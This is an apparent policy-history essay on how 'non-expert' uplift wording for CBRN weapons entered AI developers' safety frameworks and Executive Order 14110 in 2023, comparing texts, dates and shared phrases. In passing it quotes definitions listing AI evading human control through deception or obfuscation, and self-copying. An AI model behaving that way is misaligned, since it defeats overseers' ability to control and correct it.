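# Non-expert uplift in government AI policy and in developers' safety frameworks

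## What a novice threshold says, and how influence on its wording can be shown

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies setting out which model abilities call for which safeguards. Many of these frameworks include a novice threshold, or novice tier, which a model reaches when it would significantly help people without specialist training to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Governments have used similar language since 2023. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, referred to "non-experts", the UK's AI institute to "bad actors", and European Union texts to lowered "barriers to entry". Either group may have copied the other, or both may have taken the idea from the same researchers.

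### Frameworks, thresholds and uplift

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and a first company piloted one that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of those frameworks included capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes an ability a model might have. Once a model has that ability, or comes close, the framework calls for further testing or stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, for instance, a model at the "High" level cannot be released until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development.

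*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares thresholds based on a model's capabilities with thresholds based on the computing power used to train it or on risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Risk is the right quantity in principle, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably. The paper advises companies to use risk estimates when setting capability thresholds and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds. When it was written, in June 2024, three companies had capability thresholds (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), while regulators in the United States and the EU sorted models by computing power.

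Uplift is the ability a person gains from an AI model beyond what other resources would give. Researchers measure it with controlled trials, in which one group works on a task with the model and another works without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always support, and because researchers who study human performance use it without reference to risk.

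The usual reason for measuring uplift to novices in particular is that experts can already plan an attack, so what matters for release is whether the model enables people who otherwise could not. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*.

### What legal force the texts have

The texts to compare differ a good deal in how binding they are. An executive order has the force of law, but the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) explains that each president is generally free to amend or repeal earlier presidents' orders. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. A voluntary commitment is weaker still. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies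 promised to publish safety frameworks, with no penalty for those that did not.

EU legislation opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for a law. The official notes to the UK's *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* describe recitals as an aid to interpretation and not as substantive provisions. A recital about weapons therefore does not oblige companies to do anything, though it may affect how a court reads an ambiguous article. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company that signs it can show compliance with the EU AI Act by following it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

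A company's own safety framework bound it only as far as it chose until California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must now write, publish and comply with a framework, and the state's attorney general can enforce civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that cover safety frameworks, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But the California law leaves most of the drafting to the companies. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an arrangement in which companies design their own risk practices and public bodies check them. A state can therefore make a novice threshold enforceable without choosing any of its wording.

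### Five questions in one sentence

Take an invented threshold:

> The model would significantly help a non-expert make or release a biological weapon, compared with what that person could do using the internet as it stood in 2023.

Applying this sentence requires deciding who is receiving help, how much help counts, which weapons are covered, which stages of the work are included, and what baseline to compare against. Every real threshold of this type requires the same five decisions, and developers have made them differently.

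A definition of "non-expert" needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The Emirati company G42 sets a lower bar, a person with only introductory biology experience. Gupta and colleagues, a team led from Amazon, had to specify both limits because they were recruiting people for an uplift study. For biology, they required at least one college-level course in microbiology or a related life science and excluded anyone who had completed a degree in the field. They also excluded people with no training, reasoning that such people could not act on a model's guidance. These rules would exclude biology graduates as too expert and physics graduates who never took a biology course as not expert enough, though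 both fit Anthropic's example.

"Significantly" has no numerical definition, and neither do the alternatives "meaningful" and "material". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one framework for promising a quantitative comparison but leaving "material uplift" undefined. Gupta and colleagues chose their own cutoff, a statistically significant gain of more than a tenth of the scoring range, but another team could defend a twentieth or a quarter.

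The invented sentence covers only biological weapons, while Amazon's threshold covers all four CBRN types. OpenAI's High tier covers only "known" biological and chemical threats; help with novel threats belongs to its Critical tier.

The choice between "and" and "or" can affect which stages a model must help with to cross a threshold. A model that helped only with making a weapon would cross a threshold worded "make or release", but a developer could argue that it had not crossed one worded "make and release". An earlier Anthropic threshold, quoted in the March 2025 edition of METR's survey, covered "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons, while the later version has "create/obtain and deploy".

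Stages also complicate the question of how much help counts. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, model an attack as a chain in which every necessary stage has to succeed, so that the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Suppose a novice must complete two stages, with a 10 percent chance of success at one and a 1 percent chance at the other. The overall chance of success is 0.1 percent. A model that makes success at the easier stage certain raises the overall chance to 1 percent, a tenfold increase, though 99 attempts in 100 still fail. Whether the increase is "significant" depends on whether one looks at the ratio or the difference, and the adjectives in the frameworks don't specify which.

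The baseline may matter most in the long run. OpenAI measures against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's earlier wording used the online resources of 2023. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. Amazon's baseline, other publicly available research or tools, has no date, so it changes as new tools appear. If "tools" includes a rival's chatbot, a new model that is no better than the rival's counts as giving no uplift, however much both help novices. That reading is plausible, since Gupta and colleagues list "existing AI" as part of Meta's baseline.

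Legal texts can leave some of the five points open. SB 53 counts "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon among its catastrophic risks if the resulting harm is large enough. "Expert-level" describes the assistance, and the person receiving it can be a beginner or a professor, so it would be a mistake to classify the clause as a novice threshold.

### Changing one noun

Two variants of the invented sentence change only the term "non-expert". The first uses "malicious actor", and the second uses "low-resourced actor", meaning a person or group with little money, equipment or staff.

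| Who receives the help | "Non-expert" | "Malicious actor" | "Low-resourced actor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, untrained, poor | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Hostile, untrained, with a rich backer | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Hostile, trained biologist, poor | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Hostile, trained team, well funded | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Untrained and poor, acting from curiosity with no wish to harm | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

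Replacing "novice" with "malicious actor" extends the threshold to every hostile expert, even a state laboratory, but excludes reckless amateurs. "Low-resourced actor" covers experts with little money and leaves out well-funded novices.

At least one developer had novices with money in mind. In its earlier threshold, Anthropic assumed attackers with funding and up to a year to spend, but no specialised expertise at the start. Google DeepMind wrote its threshold around "low to medium resourced actors" and did not mention expertise. Anterola and colleagues take this phrase to imply a level of skill similar to that in the Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds, though they add that the convergence is "only textual". Even that seems to overstate the similarity, because the wording also differs. A microbiologist with a small budget falls under Google DeepMind's phrase but outside OpenAI's "novice".

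So a government text and a company text that both discuss the risk of AI and weapons may be about different people. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, on the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit, refers to "malicious actors" acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. That phrase doesn't specify a skill level, so no company could have taken a novice tier from it.

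### Three things a government might have influenced

A government might have caused companies to adopt frameworks at all, to cover weapons in them, or to include a tier for novices. Companies' choices show that a framework can lack a weapons category, or cover weapons without a novice tier. Cohere's framework has no weapons category. xAI's covers CBRN weapons, but its threshold is the share of restricted questions that the model answers, which must stay below one in twenty, and doesn't mention novices. NVIDIA lists CBRN among its risks and doesn't mention novices either. Microsoft puts help to low-skilled actors at "Critical", its top level, and help to people with a medium level of skill one level down. OpenAI's framework has both a weapons category and a novice tier.

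There is good evidence that governments influenced whether companies published frameworks. The number of companies with capability thresholds rose from three in June 2024 to nine by March 2025. The deadline set by the Seoul commitments, a summit in France in early 2025, fell between those dates, and the UK Government had announced that companies without a published framework would publish one. Both the timing and the stated purpose of the commitments are consistent with government influence. It is harder to credit the commitments with the frameworks that companies had already published, the earliest of them in September 2023.

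Evidence that governments got companies to write frameworks does not show that governments gave them the wording of the novice tier. The Seoul commitments require thresholds for "severe risks" but mention neither weapons nor novices, and they let a company define its thresholds by something other than capabilities.

### What would show who influenced whom

Publication dates are limited evidence of influence, because a document is published only at the end of drafting. The Congressional Research Service notes that officials and subject specialists within agencies first propose or prepare many executive orders, and that the White House may announce an order while drafting continues. Companies also circulate drafts before publishing them.

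A more basic problem is that an earlier government date is only weak evidence of government influence. If a government led, its text should come out first almost every time. If the government and a company both drew on the same researchers, and neither saw the other's draft, the government's text would still come out first about half the time. An earlier government date is therefore roughly twice as likely under government leadership as under a common source, which moves an undecided reader only from even odds to two to one in favor of government leadership. Dates are more useful for ruling out influence. An order from October cannot have shaped a policy that a company finished in September, unless the company had seen a draft or heard what was coming.

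Shared wording can be stronger evidence of influence if it is distinctive. Two people with the same worry will both write "significantly" and "expert" without any contact. An unusual list in the same order is better evidence, and a shared mistake is better still. OpenAI's framework refers to a "CDC Class A biological agent", but the CDC, the US public health agency, sorts such agents into categories, not classes. If "Class A" appeared in a later government text, it would probably not be a coincidence. Showing who had copied from whom, or whether both had copied from somebody else, would still require dates and drafts.

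People who worked on both sides, government and developer, are a plausible channel of influence. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with the UK's institute, gives technical help to the EU's AI Office and belongs to a consortium of NIST, the US standards institute. Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model developers, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. These contacts created opportunities for influence, but they do not show that a particular phrase passed through them, or in which direction.

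Stated reasons and citations are more direct evidence of influence. The Seoul commitments called on companies to explain how they had decided on their thresholds, and to take input from their home governments where appropriate, so a company that had borrowed a government's wording had an occasion to say so. The lack of a citation is only weak evidence against borrowing, because companies seldom footnote their policies carefully. A citation that does appear may be a courtesy that a lawyer added at the end. It also matters who is citing whom. Gupta and colleagues' comparison of frameworks lists "non-experts" under NIST's guidance and attaches it to Executive Order 14110, which links two US government texts but doesn't link any company to them.

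What developers do after a government text changes can also be evidence of its influence. If companies had dropped their novice tiers soon after the order was revoked, that would have been strong evidence that they had kept the tiers because of the order. Keeping them is harder to interpret. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) still described an emerging industry consensus on a core biosafety threshold. The companies may have had their own reasons all along, or the order may have prompted the wording, which by 2025 was part of evaluations and staff habits that nobody wanted to redo.

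Two texts may have similar wording because they drew on a common source, even if neither copied the other. For example, a biosecurity researcher might spend the spring briefing people at an AI company and the White House on the danger of AI helping "individuals without formal training". By autumn, both could have published similar wording a few weeks apart and thanked the same person in their acknowledgements. The dates would suggest that one followed the other, though neither had copied. To tell this apart from copying, one has to find the older source and check whether the company's text shares a feature that the government added to it, such as an extra stage, a changed noun or a mistake. If it does, the company probably worked from the government's text or a draft of it.

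## How the non-expert wording arose between spring and September 2023

OpenAI used "non-expert" in connection with weapons in March 2023. In July, a group of researchers published a white paper on regulating "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general models that could threaten public safety. Their list of dangerous abilities includes letting a non-expert design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons. Executive Order 14110 used similar language that October, possibly drawing on the white paper. Neither the commitments the White House announced in July nor the safety framework Anthropic published in September specified a skill level in its passage on weapons.

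### A white paper with authors at the companies

Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft co-wrote the white paper. So did two people from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, according to CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The paper states that authorship does not imply endorsement by any organisation, so it would be unfair to treat its non-expert example as OpenAI or Microsoft policy. Employees could still have carried the wording to or from their companies without their employers endorsing it.

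The researchers wanted governments to set safety standards for frontier models, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance, perhaps through licences. They also proposed defining frontier AI by its potential for dangerous abilities. A list of these abilities would therefore help determine which models the state regulates, though they conceded that their definition was not yet precise enough to determine this.

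The non-expert example would be a hard threshold to reach because it pairs the least skilled user with one of the hardest tasks. The user has to both design and synthesize the weapons, and the weapons have to be new, so a model that helped a non-expert reproduce a known agent would not qualify. The example does not define "non-expert", but the researchers give a baseline elsewhere in the paper. An ability counts as dangerous only if access to it significantly increases the risk of harm compared with what people could do without the model.

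Other passages do not mention the user's skill. When the researchers discuss testing, their example is the ability to design new biochemical weapons. Their example of a model at the highest risk level is an assistant that could design a new pathogen and order its manufacture on its own, which makes the user's training more or less irrelevant. The non-expert was one of several illustrations, and the researchers did not use it to distinguish risk levels.

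The date of the white paper's non-expert example is also uncertain. The example appears in a version dated 7 November 2023, eight days after President Biden signed the order, so the researchers could have taken the phrase from the order while revising the paper. CNAS's commentary of 24 July confirms that the paper was out by then and that people in Washington were reading it, but it does not quote the example. This evidence does not settle whether the researchers wrote "non-expert" in July or added it later, and any argument that the phrase predates the order needs a text with a firmer date.

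In a footnote to the white paper, the researchers credit their comparison between having and not having the model to the risk assessments that OpenAI had published for GPT-4.

### What OpenAI's testers reported in March

A system card describes a model's risks and the tests its developer ran. OpenAI released the *GPT-4 System Card*, which has a section on weapons, with the model in March 2023. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (2023) described that three-page section the same month, so OpenAI cannot have added it after the order.

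Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had experts test it on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They put the same questions to the model and to ordinary search engines, and found that research took less time with the model. OpenAI concluded that much of the risk came from GPT-4's ability to find obscure public information and compile it in a form "understandable to a non-expert user". It added that the information was most likely to be useful to individuals and non-state actors without access to "formal scientific training".

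These two phrases contain most of the parts of a novice threshold, namely a type of user, a type of help and a baseline. But OpenAI was reporting a test result and had not announced a level of help to novices at which it would hold a model back. The finding was only that novices would gain more than other people, so everyone's gain could still be small. OpenAI also cautioned that access to GPT-4 was not enough for anyone to obtain a weapon, that its answers were often vague or wrong, and that the testers had not tried to estimate how likely misuse was.

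The "novice" in OpenAI's current framework has a basic relevant technical background, and so also differs slightly from the untrained person OpenAI described in March 2023. Someone with a year of university chemistry could be a novice under the current definition, but seems to fall outside the 2023 group because they have had some formal scientific training.

OpenAI cited NATO's definition of "proliferation", which covers attempts by states or non-state actors to "develop, acquire, manufacture, possess, transport or transfer" weapons of mass destruction and refers to the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's own list of stages, "develop, acquire, or disperse", is similar. So the company was borrowing security vocabulary from an intergovernmental body well before the executive order. NATO's definition does not mention skill, however. OpenAI or its testers added that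 part, and the system card does not separate the testers' phrasing from the staff's. A specialist in arms control may well have supplied "non-expert", in which case the word was already in use before OpenAI adopted it.

### A list without a user, in May

Two months after GPT-4 came out, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test their models for abilities that could cause very large-scale harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and many also worked on the July white paper.

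"Model evaluation for extreme risks" listed nine dangerous abilities. One was "weapons acquisition", which included gaining access to existing weapons and contributing to new ones, for instance by providing "actionable instructions" for a biological weapon. The paper did not specify who would follow the instructions, so the entry covered models that could guide a beginner as well as models whose instructions only a professional could use.

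They did note, though, that a model doesn't need every ability an attack requires, because the user can supply some of them or hire people who can. They also remarked that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail when they attempt harm on this scale. On this view, the user's skill varies from case to case, and a developer should ask whether the model's abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm if somebody misused it, which doesn't require assuming that the person is a novice.

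One version of the paper is dated 22 September 2023, more than a month before the order. So even if the entry on weapons changed over the summer, it did not change in response to the order's published text.

The white paper differs in this respect even though many of the same people were involved. In May they wrote about AI and biological weapons without mentioning non-experts, although OpenAI's system card had been public for two months and two of the authors worked at OpenAI. "Non-expert" was evidently not yet a set phrase among them.

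### The White House commitments of 21 July

The negotiations with companies began in May 2023, when President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House fact sheet that CNAS reproduced with comments. The White House hosted a further meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request. The administration also consulted twenty other governments about the commitments. On 21 July it announced that seven companies had accepted them: the four from the May meeting plus Amazon, Meta and Inflection.

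The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, contains eight commitments. In the one on red-teaming (deliberately trying to get a model to do harmful things to find its weaknesses), the companies promised to give significant attention to several topics when they red-team major new models. One topic is biological, chemical and radiological weapons. The concern is that a model might "lower barriers to entry" for developing, designing, acquiring or using them. International and European texts later reused this language.

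In economics, a barrier to entry is something that keeps new competitors out of a market. Applied to weapons, the phrase suggests people who cannot obtain them at present, but it doesn't specify what is stopping them. These newcomers may be novices who lack knowledge, or they may lack money or materials, like a professor of microbiology with no laboratory. A model that made an expert's work cheaper without teaching a beginner anything would lower a barrier to entry but not cross a novice threshold. The clause is therefore broader than OpenAI's wording from March.

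In one respect it is narrower. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for nuclear weapons too, and the commitments leave them out of this list.

The clause gives the companies something to look for but does not specify a result that would oblige them to act. It has no baseline, and no word such as "significantly" to indicate how much a barrier must be lowered to matter. A company could find that its model lowered every barrier on the list and release it anyway without breaching the clause, although under another commitment it should publish its safety evaluations as far as it responsibly could. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) noted that there seemed to be no yardsticks for judging whether the companies had kept their promises. The commitments that mention particular models also apply only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so they did not cover GPT-4.

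### Who proposed the words

In *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, O'Brien and Miller (2023) wrote for the Associated Press that the administration had "brokered" the safeguards. The White House said it had "secured" them. Both verbs put officials at the centre of the process, but neither O'Brien and Miller nor Axios attributes any clause to a particular company or official.

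Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published five days after the announcement, describes a more active role for the company, which was "pleased to advocate for and join" the commitments. Anthropic had reasons to push for testing in biology in particular. Over the previous six months it had spent more than 150 hours testing its own model with biosecurity experts, it was briefing officials on the findings, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had raised the subject in Senate testimony.

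But Anthropic used different vocabulary. It warned that models without safeguards could let a "bad actor" work faster than someone with only internet access and do things that were otherwise out of reach. Neither "barriers to entry" nor "non-expert" appears in the post. If Anthropic had written the weapons clause, one might expect to find some of the clause's wording in the company's post that week. This is only slight evidence against Anthropic's authorship, because different people may have written the two texts.

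The topics in the commitments give a better idea of where the content came from. Besides weapons, the companies agreed to test for "system interaction and tool use", and OpenAI's system card has a section on interactions with other systems. They also agreed to test whether models can copy themselves, which is close to what Shevlane and colleagues had listed in May as "self-proliferation". Tim Fist pointed out in CNAS's commentary that the commitments cover the class of models that the July white paper argued for regulating. According to Axios, the White House admitted that it could not know whether a given AI product was safe. It therefore probably relied on companies and researchers for its list of things to test.

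If that is right, whoever drafted the weapons clause could have used "non-expert" but wrote something vaguer, perhaps without deliberately choosing between them. Biosecurity researchers talked about AI lowering barriers to weapons often enough that a drafter could have written the phrase without consulting any source. The seven companies may also have found it easier to accept a clause that didn't commit them to a view on who was dangerous.

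The White House also said on 21 July that it was already developing an executive order on AI. Any company that wrote a safety policy after that date knew an order was coming, though not necessarily what would be in it.

### Anthropic's first policy, 19 September

Anthropic (2023) was the first company to adopt a safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. Anthropic loosely modelled these levels on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to replicate autonomously, or if access to it would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe.

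The policy says a model could increase that risk by "proliferating capabilities, lowering costs, or enabling new methods of attack". None of the three is limited to users of a particular skill level. Proliferating capabilities would presumably include teaching novices, but a model could also reach ASL-3 by only making attacks cheaper for trained people or by giving experts a new method. The threshold therefore covered help to a broader range of people than the novice tiers that developers adopted later. It was stricter about the scale of harm, since Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

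Anthropic expected the risk to rise first among "non-state attackers", including terrorists, hackers and industrial spies. The policy leaves about ten non-state groups out of this category because they have the resources or backing of a state. Since the category is based on resources, it includes both a lone amateur and a terrorist cell with two virologists.

Before releasing an ASL-3 model, Anthropic expected to have experts try to extract dangerous help from it. It said it might also run controlled trials of uplift, whose participants would be people "with similar levels of expertise to real threat actors". Anthropic didn't specify those levels. It planned to work out with biosecurity specialists which actors might attempt which attacks, and then design its tests. In September 2023 the company had therefore left the attacker's skill level open, and the trials would have recruited people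 with doctorates if the specialists had concluded that real attackers tend to have them.

The baseline was much more definite. Anthropic measured risk against what people could already do with resources such as search engines and textbooks, as OpenAI's testers had measured GPT-4 against search engines. A footnote excludes rival companies' language models from the baseline, to avoid a "race to the bottom". However, a summary table in the policy refers to a baseline without large language models, while Anthropic's web announcement refers to "non-AI baselines". A specialised AI tool for biologists could be part of the baseline under the first phrase but not the second.

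### What copying looked like

Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, and credited the idea of such a policy to the group and to Paul Christiano, one of Shevlane's co-authors. It also wrote that its commitments were in the spirit of emerging government proposals in the UK, EU and US, and repeatedly referred to the White House commitments.

One sentence in Anthropic's September policy reproduces three phrases from the July text, in the same order. Anthropic introduces that sentence as keeping to its earlier commitments. Under the July text, companies should limit access to model weights, the files that contain a trained model, to "those whose job function requires it". They should also have a "robust insider threat detection program" and a secure environment that reduces the risk of "unsanctioned release".

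Anthropic's staff had the July text and were willing to copy from it, yet the ASL-3 definition contains neither "barriers to entry" nor the four stages of development, design, acquisition and use. The nearest match is "lowering costs", which is only loosely similar. The commitments therefore seem to have shaped what Anthropic promised about security but not to have supplied its threshold for weapons. Anthropic had also lobbied for the commitments, so the shared sentence on security may repeat language that it or another company first proposed to the White House.

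### Whose words they were

| 2023 | Text | Who receives the help | Baseline | Use of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI, system card | A "non-expert user"; people without formal scientific training | Search engines | Reports a test result |
| May | Shevlane and colleagues | Not specified | None | Lists abilities to test for |
| July | White paper on frontier AI regulation (November version) | A non-expert | What people could do without the model | Illustrates which models to regulate |
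| 21 July | White House commitments | Not specified | None | Lists topics for testing |
| 26 July | Anthropic, red-teaming post | A "bad actor" | Internet access alone | Reports a test result |
| 19 September | Anthropic, first policy | Not specified, with "non-state attackers" the first concern | Search engines and textbooks | Triggers safeguards |

Based on these dates, the first known use of "non-expert" in the discussion of AI and weapons was by a company. The researchers' white paper was next, if its July version included the term. "Barriers to entry" comes from the White House text, which the government published and seven companies agreed to. The companies themselves introduced the search engine as a baseline.

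No government text in this sequence mentions skill, so OpenAI could not have taken the word from one. OpenAI credited NATO for its definition of proliferation, and Anthropic credited the White House for its security measures and a federal laboratory standard for its system of levels. Neither credits a government for its description of the people a model might help, which is stronger evidence against borrowing because both companies cite official sources elsewhere. The wording could still have passed between officials and the companies in private conversations, which were under way by May at the latest.

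By the end of September, OpenAI had described the novice but tied no safeguard to the description, while Anthropic's threshold for triggering safeguards did not mention novices. Only the white paper used the non-expert to help define which models should face special rules, and it was a non-binding proposal.

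## Executive Order 14110 and its non-expert clause, October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Section 3(k) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model that could pose serious security risks. One example of such a risk was making it much easier for "non-experts" to obtain CBRN weapons. None of the government texts from earlier in 2023 had linked concerns about weapons to the user's skill.

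The clause only helped describe a class of models. In practice, whether a company had to report to the government depended on how much computing power it used. The clause's wording is so close to the July white paper's that the drafters probably worked from the paper's list, or had help from somebody who did.

### What put a model in the category

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) limits the category of "dual-use foundation models" to models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its training data, without hand-labeled examples. A model must also have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and be useful across a wide range of contexts. Finally, it must perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it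 would.

The order lists three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts obtain CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. Because these are only examples, a model could qualify without helping non-experts, for instance by giving trained chemists a method that was new to them. A model that was very good at teaching people to poison others could still fall outside the category if it had only five billion parameters.

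A model met the definition even if the developer gave it to users with safeguards meant to block the dangerous abilities. The drafters evidently wanted to classify models by what they could do without safeguards, since users can sometimes get around these or, if they have the weights, remove them with further training.

The main duty for companies in this category came from Section 4.2, which gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models to report to the federal government. The reports had to cover training plans, who held the model weights and how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests. A company that found its model could guide a novice through making a weapon would have had to report that result and any measures it had taken in response, but Section 4.2 did not require it to take any measures or delay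 the release. In a company's safety framework, by contrast, such a finding triggers stronger safeguards.

The order also needed a way to tell which companies should report, ideally before they had finished training anything. The Secretary was to define technical conditions for this. Until then, a company had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters had to report them too, if the cluster had a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly at that limit, running flat out, would need

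t = 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds

or about eleven and a half days, to train a model up to the general reporting limit.

Under the interim rules, nobody had to decide who counted as a non-expert. The reporting requirement depended only on whether a model's training used more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how much chemistry the model could explain or how well.

Section 4.2 covers models trained mainly on genetic sequences at a thousandth of the computing power it sets for other models. Yet such models hardly fit the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which requires broad training data and a wide range of contexts. These specialised tools are mostly useful to people who already know some biology, so whoever added the lower limit seems to have been thinking about experts at least as much as novices.

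### Two descriptions of the same danger

Section 4.2 uses a different phrase about weapons from the one in the definition. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, companies were to report the results of any tests they had conducted on several topics, including lowering the barrier to biological weapons for "non-state actors".

| | Definition, section 3(k) | Reporting duty, section 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
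| Who receives the help | "Non-experts" | "Non-state actors" |
| How much help | "Substantially lowering the barrier of entry" | "Lowering the barrier to entry" |
| Which weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Biological |
| Which stages | "Design, synthesize, acquire, or use" | "Development, acquisition, and use" |
| Baseline | None | None |

The phrase that came closest to imposing a duty refers to non-state actors, who may be highly trained, and does not mention novices. The duty was also light, because it covered tests a company had already run and did not require any testing.

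Section 3 has 33 lettered definitions, including entries for "omics", "Open RAN" and "watermarking", but none for "non-expert". The term has no lower limit, so it includes people who could not follow even simple instructions. Its upper limit is also unclear. A hospital doctor knows a good deal of biology but may never have grown a virus, and the order gives no way to decide whether that doctor is an expert.

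"Barrier" is as open to interpretation in the order as it was in the July commitments. A model would arguably lower the barrier if it found an untrained person a cheap source of equipment, even if it taught them nothing. OpenAI's description in March was narrower because it concerned information that a non-expert could understand.

The verb "synthesize" fits chemical compounds and DNA, but not radiological or nuclear weapons, which are also on the list. The clause has no verb such as "build" or "produce" that would suit a nuclear bomb, though a court could have read "acquire" broadly enough to cover making one. The mismatch suggests that somebody started with a phrase about chemical and biological weapons and later added the others without changing the verbs.

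The clause gives no baseline for "lowering", so it is unclear whether a model should be compared with the internet, textbooks or models already on sale.

These gaps would be serious in a rule that companies had to apply before each release. They mattered much less in a definition applied by counting operations, which may be why nobody filled them before the order took effect.

### The definition beside the white paper

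Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July white paper, defined frontier models in a very similar way.

| | White paper | Executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Training | "Broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" | "Broad data; generally uses self-supervision" |
| Range | "A wide range of downstream tasks" | "A wide range of contexts" |
| Later changes | Counts if fine-tuning could make it a severe risk | Counts if it "could be easily modified" to be dangerous |
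| Weapons | A non-expert could "design and synthesize" new biological or chemical weapons | Non-experts could "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons |
| Disinformation | Persuasive and individually tailored | Not listed |
| Cyber | "Unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities" | "Powerful offensive cyber operations" |
| Human control | Evading it "through means of deception and obfuscation" | Evading it "through means of deception or obfuscation" |

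Some of these matches are better evidence of borrowing than others. The first, the wording about broad data and self-supervision, is almost worthless as evidence. Anderljung and colleagues credit it to the 2021 Stanford University paper that introduced the term "foundation model". By 2023 anyone who worked on AI policy could have known that definition, so the drafters of the order may have taken it directly from the Stanford paper.

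The cyber examples in the order and the white paper share a topic and the word "offensive". The order adds that the attacks would work through "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which closely matches the wording of a warning in a white paper footnote. The order's drafters may have read the footnotes, but the wording is also common in computer security.

The match on weapons is better evidence. The word "non-expert" alone would not show much, because OpenAI had used it in March, but the order also uses "design" and "synthesize" together, in the same sequence as the white paper. The white paper applied those verbs only to biological and chemical weapons, which they suit. This would explain how "synthesize" ended up in a clause that also covers nuclear weapons.

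The last row is the most persuasive. "Through means of" is slightly clumsy English, and most people would write "through" or "by means of". Plenty of people in 2023 worried that AI systems might deceive their overseers, but two groups of writers are unlikely to have arrived separately at "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order changed "and" to "or" and added "or oversight", as a lawyer might. It also lists its three examples in the white paper's sequence, with disinformation removed. (Section 4.5 deals with synthetic content separately.)

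The order's rules also work in a similar way. Because their definition was imprecise, Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with models trained on some very large amount of computing power. The order likewise describes dangerous abilities to state its purpose, but uses a limit on operations to determine which models it covers.

### What the government added

The clause's terms "barrier of entry", "acquire" and "use" are not in the white paper's example, but the White House commitments of 21 July referred to lower "barriers to entry" for developing, designing, acquiring or using weapons. The drafters seem to have taken "non-experts", "design" and "synthesize" from the white paper, adapted the other three terms from the commitments, and replaced both lists of weapons with the standard chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

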